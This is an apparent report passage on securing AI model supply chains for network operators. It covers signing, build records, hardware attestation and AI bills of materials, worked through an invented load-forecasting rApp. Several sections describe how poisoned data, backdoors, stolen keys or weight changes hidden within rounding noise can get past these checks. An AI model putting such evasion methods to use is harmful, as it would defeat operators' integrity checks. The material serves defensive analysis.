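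The keyless method relies on Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools and services. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training system first proves its identity through a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log from which no one can delete entries. The supplier ships proof of the log entry with the model, so an operator can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

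The log also makes misuse visible. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the entry is public, and Sigstore advises signers to watch for signatures they did not make. A supplier that does not want competitors to see how often it releases models can run a private Sigstore instance or use ordinary certificates.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how an operator checks a model it receives. The operator's software validates the signature on the manifest, hashes the received files and compares the results with the manifest. Any mismatch is enough to reject the model. In Red Hat's demonstration, a small Granite language model passed this check, then failed it after the tester deleted the model's configuration file.

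The operator also has to specify whose signature it expects. The people behind the fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face could have signed their files under their own name, and a check for any valid signature would have accepted them. Operators using the OMS tool therefore enter the expected signer's identity and the provider that vouches for it. CoSAI recommends a deployment policy that lists the identities an organisation accepts and can include other rules, such as a ban on pickle files.

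A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested the common practice of signing only parts of a release, such as the weights or the container image, with an attack that used templates and metadata files outside the signed set. The attack fails if the defender signs the whole release and verifies all of it when the model runs.

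CoSAI advises operators to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it, because someone could alter the stored files in between.

### Signing times and adoption

Sigstore timed an early version of its model-signing software in a single run. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, the software signed a 14-gigabyte language model in 2.1 seconds and verified it in 1.8. Each step took about two minutes on a machine with two virtual processors. If time grows in proportion to size, verifying OTel 2.0 would take about eight seconds on the larger machine and nine minutes on the smaller, which is a long wait if an operator has to restart the model during an outage. A 215-megabyte image model took less than two seconds even on the smaller machine, and a load forecaster would probably be no bigger.

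Hashing speed depends heavily on the method. Sigstore's fast result came from hashing one-gigabyte pieces in parallel. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing a file from start to finish on a CPU can take up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has only about 1.6 billion parameters. Moving the hashing to the GPU made it up to 269 times faster than the paper's CPU baseline.

Hashing on the GPU can also improve security. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that when a CPU checks a model and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker may be able to change it in between. The Diffusers flaw, with its 0.3-second gap, was the same type of problem. Sentry closes the gap by hashing the weights after they reach GPU memory.

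According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs each model just before publication, so the signature does not cover anything that happened during training. In one of its examples, a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, the signature identifies NVIDIA as the publisher, but a buyer still has to trust NVIDIA's statement that Meta trained the model.

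Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from the same service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. An operator should therefore verify the certificate through a separate channel and keep its own copy.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model site, signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. Publishers did not have to learn anything new, which should help adoption, but anyone who took over a publisher's account could also get valid signatures. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported that many repositories still offered limited cryptographic assurance about a model's origin, training data or later changes.

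### Build records and training runs

A signature shows who approved a set of files but not how the files were made. CoSAI recommends two further kinds of signed claim. One describes the production process and its inputs, and the other describes a property of the model, such as its benchmark score.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which came from ordinary software, is the most developed specification for process claims. Its records use the in-toto format, which attaches a signed claim to a list of files and their hashes. SLSA defines the claim's fields, and the table shows their values for the June release of the invented load-forecasting rApp.

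| Field | What it records | Entry for the rApp |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The finished files and their hashes | Container, weights and configuration |
| Builder | The platform that ran the build | The supplier's training service |
| Build type | The template for the process | Fine-tuning of the forecaster |
| External parameters | Settings that a user of the platform can choose | Code repository and branch, learning rate |
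| Resolved dependencies | Files the build fetched, with their hashes | Time-series parent model, traffic data, software libraries |
| Metadata | Run identifier, start and finish times | Run 212, 3 June, 02:10 to 05:45 |

The operator compares the record with what it has approved. If it approved one version of the parent model in April and the June record has a different hash for the parent, the operator can stop the release and ask why. Without the record, both companies might miss a change to the parent model between monthly builds.

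The builder writes the record, so the operator has to trust the builder, which SLSA defines to include the hardware and the people who run the service. Under SLSA, users should accept only specific pairs of signer and builder, so that one company cannot vouch for another's platform. The list of dependencies is only "best effort", even at Build Level 3, so a supplier may have used a dataset that is missing from it.

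In October 2023 Google proposed treating a training run as a build and the training data as a dependency, so that SLSA would need no special extension for AI. Google acknowledged that more work was needed on how to describe datasets and pretrained models. The ready-made build platforms that supported SLSA at the time suited only training that did not need GPUs or similar chips, which might include a small load forecaster but would not include OTel 2.0.

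Data also differs from a software dependency in that the buyer may be unable to inspect it. An engineer who sees the name and version of a software library can usually download the library and examine it. The rApp's buyer gets the hash of another operator's traffic log but has no right to see the log itself, and cannot judge the data's quality from the hash. The hash becomes useful if someone later discovers that the dataset was bad, because the supplier can then search its records for that hash and find every release that used the data.

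Attackers have already published malicious software with valid build records. SLSA (2026) describes how, in May, attackers planted code in the build cache of TanStack, a JavaScript project. The code ran during a genuine release and read the project's identity token from the build machine's memory. The attackers used the token to publish 84 malicious packages, whose build records correctly listed the repository, the workflow and the branch or version that started the build. SLSA concluded that the valid records had not protected users.

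A few weeks later, on 1 June, attackers published more than 30 packages under a Red Hat name. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that they used a maintainer's account to push a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches, and that these packages also had valid SLSA records. A policy that accepted only builds from the main branch could have stopped the Red Hat packages, if their records gave the branch correctly. It would not have stopped the TanStack packages, because their records matched the genuine process.

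*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes combining such checks in a gate that every model and dataset must pass before entering a trusted system. The gate would verify the signed claims about training and release, scan the files and restrict how they load. The paper outlines how to evaluate the gate and plans a fuller study, but the design is still to be tested.

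### Why repeating the training is a poor check

With ordinary software, an independent party can check the builder's work by compiling the same source code in the same environment and comparing the result with the released file, bit for bit. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that the Linux distribution Debian can rebuild more than 96 per cent of its packages this way in its continuous tests.

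Rerunning training rarely produces exactly the same weights because computers round numbers, and the result depends on when they round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs split large sums between thousands of threads that may finish in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so tiny differences can grow. Two runs on the same data can therefore end with different weights and different hashes, even if nobody tampered with either.

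Liu and Tsai measured the problem on a much simpler operation, quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, the format that attackers used to hide a remote-access program. None recorded enough about the software and machine used for the conversion for an outsider to repeat it, partly because the GGUF format has no field for that information.

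The researchers then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published information was not enough to reproduce any file in one popular 4-bit format. When they also supplied the compiler's rounding setting and, for some models, the exact treatment of each tensor, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one type of processor and five on another. A single compiler setting removed the differences on all the platforms they tested and raised perplexity by 0.06 per cent. Producers can therefore make converted files exactly reproducible if they plan for it.

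Accepting a rebuilt model that is only close to the original would leave room for tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could change up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights by one small step each, and the changes would be hard to tell from ordinary rounding differences. Their statistical test did not detect a more targeted change to a few weights.

Rebuilding only a sample of the file is no better against a careful attacker. If a model has *N* blocks of weights and an attacker has altered *m* of them, a checker who rebuilds *k* random blocks finds an altered one with probability

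*P* ≤ *km*/*N*

With one altered block in a million, rebuilding 10,000 blocks gives at most a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

These results also affect an operator that quantizes a supplier's model to fit the computers at its network sites. The supplier's signature covers the original weights, not the converted ones the network runs. Whoever converts the model can sign the new file, but that signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor. If the operator converts the model itself, it should record the hash of the original, the version of the conversion software and the settings.

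The study did not cover training, which involves far more arithmetic. A small forecasting model may still be reproducible if the supplier trains it on one processor, with a fixed random seed and a recorded software environment. A contract could require this and give an independent laboratory access to the data. The laboratory could then retrain the model to show that the released weights came from the declared data and code. A match would not rule out poisoned examples, because the laboratory would be training on the same data.

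### Reports from protected processors

Hardware attestation can provide evidence about a training run that nobody can repeat. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create such environments for whole virtual machines.

The manufacturer equips each processor with a secret key and certifies the matching public key. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. To check what is running, a verifier sends the machine a fresh random number. The processor returns a signed report containing the hashes and that number, which shows that the report is not an old copy. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

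*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, applies attestation to training. A small program runs beside the training job in a protected virtual machine and hashes everything that enters or leaves the job, including data, settings and weights. When the job finishes, the program uses a key generated by the protected environment to sign a record of what happened. Each record contains the hash of the previous step's record, so an operator can trace the installed model back through fine-tuning to the original data, and a change to any earlier record breaks the chain. Atlas keeps the records in an extended version of Sigstore's log.

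Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning the older language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8 per cent longer, and reusing earlier results cut the time to verify records by up to half. The tests were preliminary and the models were small by current standards. The researchers also cite work by Chrapek and colleagues, who fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in protected environments with less than 10 per cent overhead.

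An operator could use the same mechanism to check a model in service. The program that runs the model would hash the weights as it loads them, and the processor would include the hash in its report. The SMO could compare the hash with the supplier's signed manifest and store the result with a timestamp. After a fault, engineers would have good evidence of which weights were running at a site. O-RAN's log requirements do not guarantee that evidence.

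Hardware reports could also ease the dispute over encrypted models in the 5G core. Spoczynski and colleagues describe a system called Laminator, which uses protected processors to certify facts about a model. A vendor could use such a processor to run a backdoor scanner on its model and give the operator a signed result without revealing the weights. The scanner could still miss a backdoor.

Most large models run on GPUs, which are harder to attest. Atlas protects data moving between CPU and GPU, but its designers list attestation of the GPU itself as a gap. In October 2025, Spoczynski and Melara wrote that hardware attestation of their GPU checks would still need Intel's next generation of the technology. The gap matters less for an xApp or rApp with a model small enough to run on a CPU.

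Atlas also assumes that the processor has no security flaws, and it excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are clues such as timing that reveal a program's secrets. These assumptions are reasonable for a locked data centre but harder to justify for equipment in a roadside cabinet, where an attacker might have hours alone with the hardware.

### The load-forecasting rApp in three cases

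Suppose the rApp's supplier signs one manifest that covers the container, the weights and the configuration, and attaches a build record. The operator's SMO checks the manifest and the build record before installation.

#### A weight altered after signing

If an intruder gets into the operator's software store and changes one number in the weights file so that the model forecasts too little load at a few sites, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. The intruder can write a new manifest but cannot sign it as the supplier. The SMO therefore rejects the package however small the change, even if no test of the model's forecasts would have detected it.

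If the intruder alters the file later, on the machine that runs the rApp, only a check at loading time would detect the change. Engineers may also have good reasons to adjust the switch-off threshold in the configuration file, but doing so would invalidate the supplier's signature. The supplier can avoid this by moving such settings to a separate file that the operator signs.

#### Data poisoned before signing

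An employee of the operator that provided the traffic data alters the records from a few sites before handing them over. The supplier, unaware of this, trains the model on the data and signs the result. The package passes every check. The signature is valid because nobody changes the files afterwards, and the build record lists the correct hash of the poisoned dataset. If the supplier trained in a protected environment like Atlas, the hardware report also correctly shows that the approved code ran on that dataset.

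Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, draws a similar lesson from the attack on the software company SolarWinds, where backdoored libraries went undetected for months partly because they had a valid signature. The article distinguishes scanning, which looks for harmful content, from signing, which shows that the content has not changed since somebody signed it. This distinction is sound, though HiddenLayer, which published the article, sells model scanners.

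Once someone discovers that a training dataset was poisoned, the supplier can use the dataset's hash to find the releases its customers should remove. Google gives a similar example, in which users learn of a flaw in a machine-learning framework and identify the models that need retraining. A supplier with no record of which datasets went into each release would have to rely on its engineers' memories or withdraw everything.

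#### A stolen signing key

On 3 June an attacker copies the supplier's private key, changes the model and signs the result. The SMO accepts the changed model because it cannot distinguish the attacker's signature from the supplier's. The supplier notices on 20 June and revokes the key. Operators that check for revocations will then reject the changed model, but one that updates its list of revoked keys once a week could accept it until 27 June. Revocation does not remove installed copies, so operators also have to search their networks for them.

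The revocation also affects genuine releases. The supplier signed the April and May versions with the same key, and the operator may need one of them as a replacement. It can safely keep them only if independent evidence shows that those signatures existed before 3 June. An entry in a public log or a timestamp signed by a third party would be sufficient, but the date inside a signature would not, since the thief could write any date.

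Suppliers can make a signing key harder to steal by keeping it in a hardware device, which Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* software supports. An attacker who controls the supplier's computer may still be able to make the device sign something, but cannot take the key and use it for months. Keyless signing goes further by using no long-lived key. The TanStack attackers got round this by taking an identity token during a release. Defending against such an attack depends on noticing the unexpected log entries and blocking the packages they record.

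### Does attestation only move trust to the signer?

Critics object that attestation replaces the question of whether a model can be trusted with the question of whether the company that signed it can be. The poisoned data case and the TanStack packages support this objection. When Google released the first stable version of the signing library, it said the guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

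CoSAI accepts that signing shifts trust, and argues that this is useful. Under its "claimant model", a producer makes signed claims and the buyer decides whose claims to believe. If a claim turns out to be false, the signature shows who made it, and the buyer can trust that company less in future. An operator still depends on the supplier, but nobody who handles the files on the way, including the repository, the network and the storage provider, can alter a signed model unnoticed. Requiring separate signatures for separate steps also forces an attacker to compromise more than one party.

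The reply is convincing about intermediaries but less so about the supplier, because a buyer can only punish false claims that it discovers. A supplier that planted the kind of backdoor Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable could keep a perfect reputation. Withdrawing trust is also hard if only two or three companies make a suitable product, or if the supplier's software already runs at thousands of sites.

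Hardware attestation again shifts part of the trust, from the supplier to the chip company. This can be a gain, because the supplier could falsify the report only by breaking the hardware or colluding with the chip company, which has little reason to help one rApp supplier deceive one operator. An operator that worries about a foreign government's influence on the chip company may see less benefit.

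### Old versions, frequent retraining and quantum computers

A signature stays valid after a model becomes outdated. Suppose the supplier fixed a serious fault in the May release of the rApp. An attacker who can interfere with delivery could send the operator the April release with its genuine signature, and the SMO would accept it. A faulty script could also send the old release by accident.

To prevent this, the supplier has to sign a version number along with the files, and the SMO has to store the lowest version it may install. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced OMS in 2025, the signature covered the list of files and did not yet support extra fields. An operator that relies on OMS alone should therefore check how its supplier signs the version. The operator also needs an approved way to override the limit in case it has to return to an older release after a fault. Because one manifest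 covers all three parts of the rApp, the SMO can confirm that it has restored the May container, weights and configuration together.

Frequent retraining requires more signatures. The computing time is trivial for a small forecaster, but Spoczynski and Melara estimate that an organisation checking dozens of variants of a large model each day could use hours of CPU time. They reduce this work with a Merkle tree, as do Gan and Ghodsi. The signing program hashes the model in blocks, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. If a block changes, the program recomputes only the hashes on the path from that block to the top. OTel 2.0 would have about 62,600 one-megabyte blocks, and a change to one would require rehashing that block and computing about 16 more hashes.

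The saving is largest when training leaves most of the model frozen and disappears if training changes most of the weights, as it did for OTel 2.0's language tensors. Sentry can also store a separate hash for each layer, so a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers.

Retraining also lengthens the chain of records. CoSAI's second maturity level links each signature to those of the model's ancestors. For a forecaster that the operator has retrained, the new record would contain the hash of the supplier's release, whose record points to the time-series parent model. However, automatic systems sign whatever they produce, so if the operator's training system is compromised, it will issue valid signatures for bad models every night. A separate signature after testing, from a system that the training service cannot control, would limit the damage.

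Quantum computers pose a longer-term threat. Many signatures today use elliptic-curve methods such as ECDSA, and a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. An attacker could then forge the supplier's signature on any model. Hashes are much less vulnerable, so the supplier could keep a manifest of today's hashes and sign it again with a quantum-resistant method.

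The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024. One of them, ML-DSA, produces signatures of 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common form of ECDSA. The larger size can be a burden for small messages, but it hardly matters for a model with a single signature over its manifest. Updating the software is harder, because suppliers have to sign with the new method and every SMO has to recognise it. Operators then have to stop accepting the old keys, since a forger could still use them.

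Operators may also need suppliers to re-sign old releases they want to keep as fallbacks. Processors that use elliptic-curve keys for attestation are harder to change because some of the keys and methods are built into the hardware. Network equipment often stays in service for ten years or more, so an operator buying attestation-capable servers now should ask how the manufacturer plans to replace those keys and methods.

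## Bills of materials for models and training data

An operator relies on the supplier's declaration to learn what went into a signed model. This is usually a software bill of materials (SBOM), which O-RAN already requires with every delivery. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the SBOM to cover models, datasets and training.

### What an SBOM omits about a model

O-RAN's rule refers to the minimum contents that the NTIA set in 2021, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, replaced in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from 13 other countries, lists 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author, its date and the tool that generated it. The other eight describe each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components.

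The two hash fields are new in the 2026 list. A supplier that meets only the 2021 list can name a model without giving its hash, leaving little more than a version label to identify the weights. Operators should therefore cite the 2026 list in their contracts.

Even the new list suits models badly. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. The invented load-forecasting rApp runs without its parent model or training data, which were needed only to produce its weights, so a supplier could follow the definition and mention neither. CISA also lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code. A supplier might claim this exemption for a safetensors file, although CISA elsewhere counts AI systems among the components an SBOM can cover. CISA added no fields for AI and referred readers to separate guidance from the G7 countries.

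CISA's rules on missing information and updates work better for models. If an SBOM field is empty, the SBOM's author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. Each new version of a product should have a new SBOM.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

Suppliers mostly write SBOMs in one of two machine-readable formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. The software security foundation OWASP runs CycloneDX, and the Linux Foundation runs SPDX. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX version 1.7. Both formats now cover models and datasets, as the table shows.

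| Information | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of type "machine-learning-model" | An AI package |
| Parent | A list of ancestors under "pedigree" | A relationship between two packages, such as "descendantOf" |
| Training data | A short entry in the model card, or a separate data component | A dataset package, linked to the model by "trainedOn" |
| Training | Learning approach and tuning method | A free-text field, or a build record |

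OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, shows how to fill in the CycloneDX fields. It identifies Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba Cloud, by its Hugging Face repository and the full hash of one revision. Separate fields name Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face, which hosts the model, as the supplier. A supplier can also list every file in the repository and declare the list complete, which gives an operator grounds to reject a package with an extra file.

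The guide is less detailed about parent models. Its example of a model adapted from Meta's Llama 3.2 lists the parent's name and publisher but no revision. If Meta later changed the weights under that name, the AIBOM would not show which version the adapted model was based on. An operator should also ask for the parent's revision and hash.

An entry can also have the right structure but contain wrong data. OWASP's guide gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on a knowledge test, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which does not contain the score. OWASP seems to have applied the margin of error, ±0.72, to the 95 per cent confidence level instead of the score. Applying it to the score would give 57.48 to 58.92. A program that checks only each field's structure would accept the mistake.

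SPDX leaves most AI information optional. According to SPDX (2024), the format has nine profiles, or sets of fields for particular purposes, and only the Core profile is mandatory. According to SPDX's *AI* page, conforming to the AI profile requires each AI package to have one declared licence (the one its producer states) and one concluded licence (the one the SBOM's author believes applies). SPDX's *Dataset* page sets the same conditions for datasets. A supplier can meet all these conditions without explaining how it trained the model.

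SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* page describes a free-text field that can cover the training data, the algorithm and any fine-tuning. An engineer can read that text, but a program would struggle to use it to check that the parent model in the June release is the one the operator approved in April. The Build profile suits that check better because it records a process's inputs and outputs separately. An operator that wants automatic checks should name the fields it needs, since a supplier could meet a request for "an SPDX file" with either kind of record.

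### The G7 guidance

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", its name for an AIBOM. The cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries issued the guidance in collaboration with the European Commission. The 50 elements, in seven groups, supplement an ordinary SBOM, so a supplier has to provide both.

| Group | Elements | Main contents |
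|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM's author, date, tool, format and signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flows, use of customers' data, intended application |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, hash, licence, description, training methods |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Provenance, content, hash, licence, sensitivity, statistics |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, link to a list of hardware |
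| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policy, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, operational performance |

The G7 agencies state that the guidance's elements are not mandatory and do not create requirements, standards or legislation, although some countries may already require similar information by law. An operator can make the elements binding on a supplier by contract. The contract should name the May 2026 edition, because ANSSI, the French agency, says in its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), that the text will probably change as AI develops.

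In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that a voluntary list cannot serve as a baseline. They also find some elements too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. "Security controls", for instance, could mean anything from a locked door to a filter on a language model's answers.

For model provenance, a larger weakness is how the G7 list handles parent models. It has no separate element for the parent model, which belongs under "model description" with the model's capabilities and limitations. A supplier could therefore write a reasonable description and leave the parent out. Friedman and Leiserson give lineage its own field.

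The G7 agencies also considered an element for a system's autonomy, which would help buyers judge how much damage a compromised system could do. They left it out because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, including safety rules. A network operator should add it, because an rApp that recommends switching off a carrier is much less dangerous than one that switches it off without human approval.

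### An AIBOM for the load-forecasting rApp

The table contains a short AIBOM for the June release of the invented rApp. The supplier would deliver the first two columns as a CycloneDX or SPDX file. The third column is the operator's own assessment.

| Entry | Supplier's declaration | Status for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Producer and release | The supplier, June release | Verifiable from the signature |
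| File hashes | Container, weights and configuration | Verifiable by hashing the files |
| Software libraries | 84 packages with versions | Largely verifiable by scanning the container |
| Model structure | Transformer with 12 million weights | Verifiable by reading the weights file |
| Accuracy | 6 per cent average error on unseen traffic | Supplier's word, though the operator can test the model on its own traffic |
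| Parent model | Name, publisher, revision and hash | Supplier's word |
| Training run | Fine-tuning, run 212, 3 June | Supplier's word, supported by a signed build record |
| Traffic data | Hourly load per cell from one suburban network, operator's name withheld | Supplier's word |
| Collection period | 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2025 | Supplier's word |
| Data licence | Permits training, forbids disclosure | Supplier's word |
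| Dataset hashes | One before cleaning, one after | Supplier's word, because the operator has no copy |
| Cleaning steps | Removed cells with over 5 per cent of hours missing, filled other gaps | Supplier's word |
| Parent's training data | "Public time-series collections", no list | Unknown |

The operator can verify the bill of materials entries that describe the files it received. It did not observe the training, so it has to rely on the supplier's word for most of the other entries. For example, it can download the declared parent model and check its hash, which confirms that the parent exists but doesn't show that the supplier started from it.

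Even the supplier does not know exactly what data the parent's publisher used. If the operator refused any AIBOM with a gap, the supplier would have a reason to replace "unknown" with something vague and reassuring, leaving the operator with less information.

Other parties could help check some of the supplier's claims. The operator that provided the traffic data could hash its own copy of the original file, and an auditor could confirm that the result matches the AIBOM. The buyer would learn neither the operator's name nor its data. The check works only if the supplier hashed the file before cleaning it, which is why the example has two dataset hashes.

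### Describing the training data

A dataset may have passed through several companies. Friedman and Leiserson distinguish between a dataset's supplier, its creator and its underlying sources. Another operator supplied the rApp's data, but the figures come from counters in that operator's base stations. If the base stations come from two vendors, the counters may define load differently, one as the share of radio capacity in use and the other as the volume of data carried. The AIBOM should specify which definition applies.

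The licence has to let the supplier sell a model trained on the data and use the data again for each monthly release. If the licence ends in December, the January release may need different data, and the forecasts could change even though the program has not.

The G7 elements include a timestamp for the AIBOM, the system and the model, but none of the ten dataset elements is a date. Friedman and Leiserson include a version or release date, which is not the collection period. A file released in January 2026 could contain traffic from 2021, when pandemic restrictions still kept many people at home. A forecasting model trained on it might predict busy suburbs and quiet city centres on weekdays. The supplier can put the collection period in the G7 element for provenance, but the operator will probably have to ask for it.

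Hashing is easy for this kind of dataset. Two years of hourly figures for 10,000 cells come to about 175 million numbers, or 1.4 gigabytes at eight bytes each, which a computer can hash in seconds. Friedman and Leiserson point out that hashing is harder for very large datasets and for collections that people keep editing, such as a shared folder of documents.

The record also needs to list the data transformations in order, because each one can change what the model learns. For example, if the supplier removes days with unusually high traffic before it fills gaps with averages, the averages will be lower than if it fills the gaps first. Friedman and Leiserson consider processing history too poorly defined in 2026 to require in a standard form. They add that a company may not know what happened to the data before receiving it. A supplier can at least archive its cleaning script and put the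 script's hash in the AIBOM.

### Why operators do not simply share traffic data

Inspecting the traffic data would give a buyer a much better check on the supplier, but the other operator has several reasons to refuse. Detailed records can show where individual subscribers were and when they used their phones. Totals for each cell are less sensitive, but a rural cell may serve only a few houses, and its traffic at night could show whether anybody was home.

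The totals are also commercially valuable. A competitor could use two years of hourly load to find the districts where the network is congested and customers are likely to be unhappy. An attacker could use the same figures to find the sites whose failure would affect the most people. The supplier's licence would therefore normally forbid it to pass the data on, as in the example.

The supplier can share statistics instead. The G7 elements include the mean, variance and range of a dataset. For a load forecaster, average load by hour, weekday and month would be more useful. An operator serving a coastal holiday area could then see that the training data had no August peak. But averages hide tampering at a few sites, so the statistics are mainly useful for judging whether the data suits the buyer's network.

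OWASP's guide shows how suppliers can declare data they cannot publish. In its example, a fictional health company fine-tunes a public model on patient records and lists the records with a name, the label "private" and an address that only authorised people can open. For most security purposes, OWASP prefers a full component entry, which has room for the data's history and signed statements about the data. A supplier of network models could use the full entry and mark the operator's name as withheld.

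### Federated training across sites

Federated learning across sites or operators makes the record much longer, because every participant sends the server a model update in each training round. With 20 participants and 50 rounds, one release incorporates up to 1,000 updates.

The participants' data may also change during training. If each site trains on its latest traffic logs, a hash from the first round won't match the data used in the last. Sites can miss rounds because they lose their connection or run short of computing capacity. A list of all 20 datasets would then be wrong for every round that a site missed.

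A useful record would list the participants in each round, along with hashes of each participant's data, the model they started from and the result. Each participant would have to sign its own entry, since the server never receives the data. Some systems also encrypt the updates so that the server can recover only their sum. The server can then record who took part but cannot keep individual updates for later inspection.

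If one participant turns out to have trained on poisoned data, nobody can subtract its contribution from the finished model, because every later round built on it. The safest remedy is to return to a copy of the model from before the participant joined and retrain without it, which requires the server to have kept the earlier copies and their hashes. The AIBOM can hold the hash of the full training record instead of 1,000 separate entries.

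### How complete published declarations are

Information about open-weight parent models usually comes from their model cards, the descriptions publishers post with their models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much of an AIBOM a program could fill in from public repositories. From 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face, they kept 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then used a free OWASP tool to generate an AIBOM for each model and score it out of 100.

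The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The average overstates how much publishers documented, because 20 of the points are for fields that the tool can fill in for any model, such as the format's name and the document's serial number. These fields supplied more than a third of the roughly 57 points that the average model earned before penalties for missing information.

The fields closer to provenance were filled in much less often. Only 39.35 per cent of the AIBOMs named a dataset, 25.40 per cent gave training settings and 16.74 per cent described technical limitations, though 73.14 per cent listed a licence. Almost every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 (0.22 per cent) had one that was more than placeholder text.

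Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. Every AIBOM lacked intended use, evaluation metrics and information about training, and it is unlikely that nearly 98,000 publishers all left them out. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The missing fields are therefore poor evidence of what publishers disclose, but they are a good reason not to rely on an automatically generated AIBOM when the supplier could write a better one.

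Records named a dataset for about 65 per cent of models with a linked research paper, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. An operator choosing between two suitable parent models could reasonably prefer the one with a paper, though this does not indicate whether either model is safe.

The highest scores went mostly to versions of well-known language models such as Llama and Gemma, many in the GGUF format. A high score does not make a model traceable, as Liu and Tsai's work on GGUF conversions showed. The scored fields that Erfan and colleagues report do not include the parent model, so their study cannot show how often publishers declare one.

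Text generators made up 84 per cent of the sample, so the figures apply more to the language models that advise engineers than to traffic forecasters. The sample also excluded private repositories, where a telecom supplier would keep its finished product.

Earlier, smaller studies had similar findings. Erfan and colleagues describe ALOHA, another AIBOM generator. Its developers tested it on 312 models and found that inconsistent model cards limited the results. Pepe and colleagues found that Hugging Face models often come with little information about their training data, licences or possible bias.

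This work measures whether publishers filled in the fields, which is much easier to study than whether the entries are accurate. Checking a declared dataset would require access to the training run. The accuracy of AIBOMs therefore remains largely unmeasured, and a more complete AIBOM may not be more accurate than a sparse one.

### Adding trust guarantees

In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds propose a "trusted" AIBOM in which signatures connect each part of a model's history to the next. Their design has separate signed records for each dataset, the training code, the configuration, the weights and the software that runs the model. Each record contains a hash of the item it describes. A "data pack" groups several datasets, which would suit a model trained at many sites.

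The record for the rApp's June weights would link to the training code and to a data pack containing the other operator's traffic file. As with build records, the supplier could follow the links from a flawed dataset or library to every model that used it.

Safronov and colleagues present the hashes as a way to detect data poisoning, but the hashes cannot reveal poisoning that happened before the supplier signed. The paper acknowledges that "trusted" does not mean secure and that the scheme assumes honest data providers and safe signing keys.

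The TAIBOM paper by Safronov and colleagues contains no experiment, and its table comparing features with SPDX and CycloneDX understates what those two formats can now do. Safronov and colleagues write that CycloneDX has no systematic way to link a dataset to a particular model, but OWASP's guide shows a model card that refers to separate entries for the model's datasets. They also write that SPDX treats datasets as generic files, although version 3.0.1 has a dataset profile. TAIBOM's actual addition is that it requires signed links, which the other formats leave to the supplier.

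TAIBOM does not yet have a way to withdraw trust, which Safronov and colleagues leave to future work. If a supplier learns that a dataset was poisoned, it needs to cancel the signed record and warn everyone who relied on a model trained on that data. Until TAIBOM supports this, an operator would still need a contract that requires the supplier to report such discoveries.

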